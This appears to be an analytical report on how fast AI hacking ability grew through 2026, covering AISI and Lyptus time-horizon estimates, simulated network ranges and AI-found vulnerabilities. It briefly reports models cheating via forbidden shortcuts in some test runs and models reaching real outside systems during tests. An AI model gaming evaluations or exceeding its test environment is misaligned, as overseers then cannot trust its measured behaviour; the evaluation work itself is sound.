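### AISI's doubling times

In early 2023, the longest hacking tasks that the best model could complete half the time would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated from this that this task length doubled about every eight months, and called the figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

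AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, dates the eight-month doubling time to November 2025 and applies it to both the 50% and the 80% horizon. In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months.

The two estimates support the conclusion that growth since late 2024 has been faster than the average since 2023. They don't show that progress almost doubled in speed over one winter, because they cover different periods. The first goes back to early 2023 and so includes slower years, while the second starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). The human times also changed. The earlier estimate relied on experts' guesses, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks.

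Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI's suite contains six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit AISI sets for these measurements. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is at least eight hours, as its results on the long tasks suggest, it is at least 30 times as long. A 30-fold increase is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, but the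 jump is still large.

AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models are a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Two points above the trend line are too few to fit a new one. The models do come from competing companies, though, which makes it less likely that the jump is a quirk of one model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that sceptics play down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and caused much less alarm. That may be a good argument about Anthropic's publicity, but GPT-5.5's similar performance supports the premise that cyber ability rose fast.

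AISI also used METR's results to calculate a comparable figure for software engineering, where the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2023, which is 131 days, or about 4.3 months (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). Hacking and software ability have thus grown at similar rates, which matters for explaining the growth in hacking.

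### The Lyptus study

AISI doesn't publish the details of its riskier tasks, so outsiders can't fully repeat its measurements. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, has made a separate estimate and published its data for download.

In an earlier, rougher study, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to tasks from five public benchmarks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours. Peters found that the time horizon doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, a tenth of what AISI reported for the same period.

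Much of that gap probably comes from the human times. Cybench records how long the fastest team took to solve each task in the original competition, not how long a typical expert would take. When a reader objected to this, Peters agreed and added that the Cybench times had also been the main basis for estimating other CTF tasks. If a task that takes a typical expert two hours is recorded as a 20-minute task, the ability of a model that solves it is greatly understated. Each model also had only one attempt per task, a weakness that Peters (2025) acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* when announcing a larger study with Jack Payne.

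The 2026 Lyptus study used 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped set the human completion times. The tasks come from seven benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and the models range from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to *Import AI 452*. The models' time horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

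The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That 360-fold increase is 8.5 doublings in roughly 84 months, or one every 9.9 months. But a 30-second task barely counts as hacking, so the doubling time since 2024 is more relevant to the claim.

GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, which the researchers called "roughly half a working day" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). The Opus 4.6 figure is 32 times the six minutes that Peters measured about eight months earlier, in 2025. At the study's own growth rate, the horizon would have grown only 2.6-fold in that time. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in the tasks, human times and testing, so the two studies can't be combined to give a growth rate.

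A three-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model could carry out three hours of a real attack. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex performed strongly on isolated tasks but completed none of the multi-step scenarios.

Lyptus then reran GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, with a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million. Its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Some of the rise may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. Even with no benefit from a larger budget, a model that succeeds half the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. To separate the two effects, Lyptus would have had to rerun the successes as well, or give the model a second attempt with the old budget.

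| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
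| AISI, from METR's results | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

In both series, the hacking estimates get shorter as the starting date gets later. We would expect this if growth has sped up, and it makes the longer estimates a poor guide to 2024–2026.

### How errors in the human times affect the trend

Human completion times are the weakest part of the data. AISI has timed people on only a minority of its tasks and has just a few timings for the six longest. Experts also differ in speed.

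If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the measured growth rate is still correct. For example, if measured horizons rise from 10 to 160 minutes over two years, they double every six months. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the true horizons are 5 and 80 minutes, and the doubling time is still six months. This may be why Peters found fast growth despite getting a horizon a tenth as long as AISI's.

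Errors that affect only the long tasks do change the result. If the 10-minute figure is right but the 160-minute figure should be 80 minutes, the horizon doubled three times and the doubling time is eight months. If experts tend to overestimate how long the hardest tasks take, AISI's trend is too steep.

There may also be an error in the other direction. People sometimes give up on a long task or run out of time, and those attempts may leave no completion time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote a task for one of METR's test suites, gives an example. A task that takes people 1 to 10 hours could end up with about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 100 hours, because only the quicker attempts count. This would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, and growth look slower. Nobody has measured which error is larger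 for hacking tasks.

### Few long tasks, few models

Six tasks of eight hours or more are a small sample for judging the strongest models. A model that could reliably solve 80% of all hacking tasks of that length, and none of the rest, would still solve all six tasks in a random selection about 26% of the time. Mythos Preview's perfect record is therefore good evidence that it can do much more than earlier models, but weak evidence of its exact horizon.

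The trend line also rests on a small number of models. To check whether any one of them was responsible for the result, AISI refitted the line with each left out in turn. The doubling time, calculated without Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year, which is fast even at the low end. The check can't detect problems with the tasks, because every version of the line uses the same ones.

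### Published solutions

Models may have seen published CTF solutions in training, and Cyber-Zero showed how much models can learn from such solutions. This could inflate scores and also create false growth, because solutions accumulate online and a newer model has probably seen more of them than an older one.

Memorised solutions could affect the Lyptus study more than AISI's, because its tasks come from public benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built its advanced tasks with two security companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. AISI keeps details of high-risk tasks private. If memorised solutions explained most of the growth, the public tasks should show faster growth than the private ones. The recent estimates of doubling times are 5.7 months for Lyptus and 4.7 for AISI, so growth was, if anything, faster on AISI's tasks.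 The comparison is rough because the estimates also differ in starting date and success rate. Irregular adds that the newest models can solve some of its private challenges that no model had solved before under its testing conditions.

Private tasks don't fully remove the problem, because a new task can resemble an old one. But people also learn from published solutions, and a model that can apply a known trick to an unfamiliar program has gained a real ability. Models can also inflate their scores by taking shortcuts that the rules forbid, which they did in 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

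### The token limit

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It also uses a simple scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, and the model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as an ordinary one needed.

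Newer models benefit more from a larger token budget, so the limit lowers their horizons more than those of older models and makes the measured doubling time longer. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. Since November 2025, AISI and Irregular have found that the best models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks.

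A fixed limit therefore hides more of the newer models' ability and makes growth look slower than it would at a higher limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, tested this by giving AI agents different budgets. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, progress appeared much faster at higher budgets, and AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget the tester picks. Newer models also scored worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

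The right budget depends on the purpose. A low limit is closer to what someone attacking thousands of small targets might spend on each, while a government pursuing one valuable target could spend far more. For the government, 4.7 months may well be too slow an estimate.

### When the scale runs out

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, researchers need tasks long enough for the rate to fall that far. If the longest tasks take 12 hours and a model solves them all, horizons of 15 and 150 hours fit the results almost equally well.

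AISI has already reached this point. It can calculate horizons for the newest models only because its token limit causes some failures, and even with the limit, the upper ends of its estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain. METR has a similar problem in software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR's trend line leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

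This is probably one reason why there are no newer growth figures than those from spring 2026. AISI published several more cyber studies between June and late October, but none updated the doubling time. Its tests of newer models have moved towards harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the latest of these networks in every completed run. This result shows continued progress but can't be converted into a doubling time. The measured growth of four to six times a year therefore covers only the period up to early 2026. Models released since then have been too good at isolated tasks for the same method to measure how much growth has sped up or slowed down.

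## Growth on attacks against whole simulated networks

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches of an attack or fix errors they caused.

### Why long attacks are hard

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step depends on the one before, and a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each. If one failure ends the attack, then:

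chance of completing the attack = p^32

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 97.5% | 44% | 21.7 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A model that succeeds at 95% of individual steps would still fail at the whole attack four times in five. If its failure rate per step fell from 5% to 1%, it would complete almost four times as many attacks. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on whole attacks.

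This simple model leaves out recovery from errors, which can matter more than avoiding them. On a range, a failed step rarely ends the attempt, because the AI can read the error message, try something else, or go back and look for another route. Suppose each try at a step works 80% of the time. With one try per step, the AI would complete all 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. With three independent tries per step, it would get through each step 99.2% of the time and complete all 32 about 77% of the time.

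Real retries help less than that because they aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood the network may make the same mistake three times. Some errors are also final, such as crashing the only machine that leads further in or, in a real company, alerting the staff. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that finds 31 of them easy can still get stuck on the other one.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

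AISI's first two ranges simulate small networks with no defenders, and the attacker starts with some access. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) compared seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Each generation did better than the one before at the same token limit, so the growth did not come only from using more tokens per attempt.

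These averages can't be meaningfully converted into a doubling time, because some steps take much longer than others. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps would take a human expert only about six of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack. The remaining ten would take the expert about 48 minutes each, roughly three times the average for the first 22. In a later post, AISI put the human time for the whole attack at 20 hours, so these times are uncertain. AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons, because two ranges are too few.

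The study also measured what a bigger token budget buys. Performance rose log-linearly, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the average by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with the larger budget, so b was about 6 for that model. An attacker needs only money to get this improvement, not technical skill, but each gain costs ten times as much as the last. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average 22 steps.

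On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on average, and no run got past the third.

### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that, with a budget of 100 million tokens, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. On this range, switching to the new model improved results about as much as increasing Opus 4.6's token budget tenfold.

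The simple model predicts a completion rate of about 46% for an average of 22 steps, somewhat higher than Mythos Preview's three in ten. With so few attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance, though the longer steps near the end would also lower the completion rate.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

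The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because it could be luck. In the simple model, the chance of success at each step would have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% to produce it. The first completions of Cooling Tower make real improvement more likely. If the improvement was real, a model's hacking ability can grow noticeably between versions that share a name, and tests done before a release may be out of date soon after it.

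These completions removed one objection to the first premise (that hacking ability rose fast). Until spring 2026, a sceptic could argue that models were getting better at exercises but couldn't carry out a whole attack, citing GPT-5.3-Codex's failures in Irregular's multi-step scenarios.

The simulated networks had none of the monitoring and defensive software that many companies use, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that it could not tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

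### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to find out. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security, reviewed the design.

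Zero Energy differs from the earlier ranges mainly in that AISI tried to leave no weaknesses in it. In The Last Ones, for example, AISI deliberately left weaknesses that together led to the goal. For Zero Energy, experts worked through how someone might attack the network and reviewed its design, as a careful company would. The protections included separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and security software on the machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models had no login details or internet access. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the research area but gave them no hints about how to do it.

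AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, though the medians are a better guide to an attack's usual time and cost. Its 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. But even 78% would be far above any success rate AISI had seen on its much easier ranges in the spring.

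GPT-6.2 Astra was also 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less per success. The success rate can't show this progress because both models had already reached 100%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the two Astra models succeeded every time. This contrast is harder to interpret. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If success had depended on many moderately difficult steps, at least one of the three models would probably have had mixed results, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. Success may instead have depended on a few hard discoveries that the Astra models could make reliably and Sol could not.

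AISI's description of how the models worked fits this explanation. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before.

Zero Energy also differs greatly from Xiaomi's training tasks, since it had no known bug to start from. A program can still check the final result, because the model had to recover a stored secret that gives administrator control. A developer could build similar networks and reward a model for breaking into them. The test results can't show whether the Astra models learned their skill that way or through more general training in problem solving.

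AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some coverage contrasted the five months it took to build the range with the five hours of the fastest attack, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it. A fair comparison would use the time human attackers take on the same network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

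### Where Zero Energy was easier than a real network

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse before the test. The result therefore shows what the models can do without the refusals and filters that an ordinary customer of the public version would face.

Security software ran automatically on the network's machines, but no person or AI system watched for alerts or responded to them. The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage while a security team tried to stop it.

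**A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.** From the beginning, they could reach internal systems that they should have had to break through to. AISI says they in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold. In the booking-site story, this would be like starting after the web server had been compromised. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about how well models move through a protected network, but poor evidence about how well they get into one from outside. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

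The mistake matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts with access. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed only half of the steps on average in a weakly defended network, even with the larger token budget. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a much better protected network every time. That is fast progress, even though neither test includes the initial break-in.

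Some smaller limitations of the simulation also made the attack easier. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it clashed with the simulation software, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The effect of the network's size on difficulty is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A real network has more to search through, but also more weak points and employees who can be tricked.

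However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. Zero Energy provides no estimate of uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. It is more relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's second threshold, a system that carries out an entire attack without human help. The Astra models came close to that threshold, but they skipped the first stage and faced no opposition.

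Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time on single tasks in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100% and 85%. Sol's failure on Zero Energy therefore shows again that a model can score 85% or more on individual skills like these and still be far from completing a hard attack.

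GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, and Sol scored 51%. If developers reward models for breaking in but not for staying hidden, stealth should lag like this. But these scores cover only two models, and evasion may simply be harder than breaking in.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI, however, says its results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in the company's highest category of cyber risk. One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. These findings seem to conflict, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning. They can both be true if Irregular's targets were better defended than Zero Energy, which followed many good security practices but had a protection missing and an accidental opening.

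### From simulated networks to real ones

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. These incidents show that hacking ability can carry over from tests to real systems, but they were not misuse, because nobody was using the models to do damage.

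In a defensive exercise, AISI also had several models look for weaknesses in a real cloud system, a type of technology that Zero Energy leaves out. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The exercise did not test whether models could follow the route past a security team.

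The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI has changed the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. However, the NCSC does not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

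This is a judgement, because nobody has tested these models against a sample of real companies. It seems reasonable, though, since many companies are less careful than the designers of Zero Energy, and an attacker can pick the weakest. The cost of computing would offer little protection. If a model got into only one real network in 50, and each attempt cost $168, each successful break-in would cost $8,400, although failed attempts might run for longer and cost more.

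The NCSC also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. At its fastest speed, the attack would be over before midnight on Friday. If the booking firm's staff read their security alerts only on weekdays, they would learn about the attack on Monday.

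Much of the NCSC's advice is therefore about leaving attackers fewer ways in. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect old systems they can no longer update or monitor. Until they do, the NCSC says, they should assume that someone may already have broken into them. It also warns that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

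## Vulnerabilities found in real software

Software that people already use provides a different kind of evidence from cyber ranges, which researchers build as tests for models to attack. But headlines about AI "finding vulnerabilities" cover four separate achievements.

Suppose a model reads the source code of the booking firm's website. It may flag a line that looks as if it mishandles long names, then produce a proof of concept showing that the bug is real, and then turn that into a working exploit. How much the vulnerability matters depends on facts outside the code, such as whether strangers can reach the flawed part over the internet and how many other firms run the same program. A flaw can matter a great deal even without an exploit that takes control of the site, for example if it lets any visitor read the customer records.

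### False alarms

Most code is sound, so even a careful reader raises many false alarms. Suppose the booking program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), and ten of them contain a vulnerability. A model that flags 90% of the flawed functions and 2% of the sound ones would give nine correct warnings and about 200 wrong ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right.

If the model also has to supply an input that triggers each flaw, and a program runs that input, the 200 false alarms disappear because the sound functions have nothing to trigger. If the model manages to trigger six of the nine real flaws, the maintainers (the people who look after the software) receive six reports, all of real flaws, but never hear about the other three. An executable check removes false alarms but also discards some real finds, and it works only if the model can't fool it, as Lyu and colleagues'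 web tests showed.

Without such a check, maintainers have had to identify false reports themselves. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, examines a typical worthless report. It named a function that did not exist, and described a crash that never happened and a made-up debugging session. Such reports were politely and confidently written and quick to generate, but a volunteer had to read each one to establish that it was false. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

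By October the reports had improved, and the same developer was arguing against people who told the project to ignore AI "slop". Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". The new problem was the number of reports. In one week of October, curl received about ten a day and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Assessing a report can take hours or days, and good ones take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

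Curl responded by handling its less serious vulnerability reports in public, so that anyone can help with them. Since 26 October, it has kept only reports of high or critical severity private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Stenberg describes the key maintainers as overloaded and the change as a way for the project to survive. His account is good evidence that AI's ability has improved, because he doesn't sell AI models and the improvement has made his work harder.

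### From one bug to thousands

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had reported 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep found in open-source software.

The same month, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Planted flaws are less realistic, but they let the organisers calculate what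 share a system missed, which isn't possible with ordinary software because the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown.

The numbers became much larger in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could fix their software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on this programme, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two levels of a four-level scale. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

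Partners don't publish most of the vulnerabilities they find, so outsiders can examine the open-source part of the project more closely. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public count. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
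| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The top row, which counts candidates, is the most likely to mislead. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone checked it, so the row mixes flagged lines with proven bugs. The third row, which counts patches, is the safest to rely on, because a maintainer who writes a patch has usually concluded that something was wrong. But it grows the slowest, and it leaves out real vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet.

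### How many were real, and how serious

Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce the findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and the firms started with the ones that looked most serious. "Valid" is also a broad category. It includes bugs that someone had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, no attacker could reach them.

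Maintainers can be much stricter than a scanning service about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a free Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with inputs to reproduce them. Anthropic rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, followed 34 of these reports. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, so it had accepted 24% of the 25 it had assessed.

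Three differences help explain the gap between the two figures, 94.2% and 24%. The firms mostly reviewed findings that seemed serious, while curl received minor ones that no person had screened. Curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so its remaining flaws are harder to find. Finally, the firms judged whether a bug was real, while curl's maintainers judged whether it broke a security promise that the software makes. An input that reproduces a bug shows that the bug is real, but not whether it breaks such a promise. In his talk, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

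Severity ratings show the same weakness. By May, the outside firms had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% high or critical. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers. Among findings rated by both, Claude placed 91.5% in the top two levels, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. These results fit the idea that models do best where checking is automatic, since a program can confirm a crash in seconds but cannot work out how much it matters to the software's users.

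The types of flaw found support the automatic-checking explanation less strongly. About 70% of the findings that Anthropic lists with a public CVE number (an entry in the shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities) are memory errors, which a detector can confirm. But many of the scanned projects are written in languages where memory errors are common, so any good searcher would find many of them. The list also includes flaws that don't make a program crash, such as ways to bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Anthropic says Mythos Preview built an exploit for a wolfSSL flaw that would have let an attacker host a convincing fake website for a bank.

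### Government code and PHP

In an early pilot, nine British government organisations spent a month using AI to scan the government's own public code. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including critical weaknesses, for £13,000 in tokens. That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, which probably cost more. Unlike an AI developer, the government has no model to promote.

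The teams dealt with false alarms in several ways. One passed each finding through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line. In one case the agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism protected the system. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had a model investigate what they flagged. The organisers concluded that how the process was designed mattered more than which model was used, and that many leading models were about equally good at scanning code.

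A larger effort, Project Dromos, produced 1,352 findings across 548 code repositories in 18 departments, an average of about two and a half per repository. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) revealed the project on 1 December, and the culture department confirmed the findings to Reuters the same day (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). One of the flaws could have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. It has not published how many were critical, so the total is a poor measure of how exposed the departments were.

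Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, probably mattered more than most of these thousands of findings. Security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This is the clearest case of AI helping to find important vulnerabilities. It also shows why a count of findings is a poor measure of importance, since the two PHP flaws would add less to the total than a batch of 45 minor curl bugs.

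OpenAI and Anthropic have also told the US government about weaknesses their models helped them find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request suggests that officials took the danger seriously. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced restrictions on access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

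### What the benchmarks separate

An appendix to Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview describes three benchmarks that use real vulnerabilities to measure different parts of hacking.

| Benchmark | Known vulnerabilities | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in open-source software | Trigger the flaw, given a description |
| ExploitGym | 898 in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and other programs | Run code of its choice and recover a secret, with standard defences off |
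| ExploitBench | 41 in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Climb a ladder of 16 abilities up to running any code, with standard defences on |

CyberGym measures the second achievement, proving that a bug is real. The best models are close to the highest achievable score. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve, which limits scores to around 95%.

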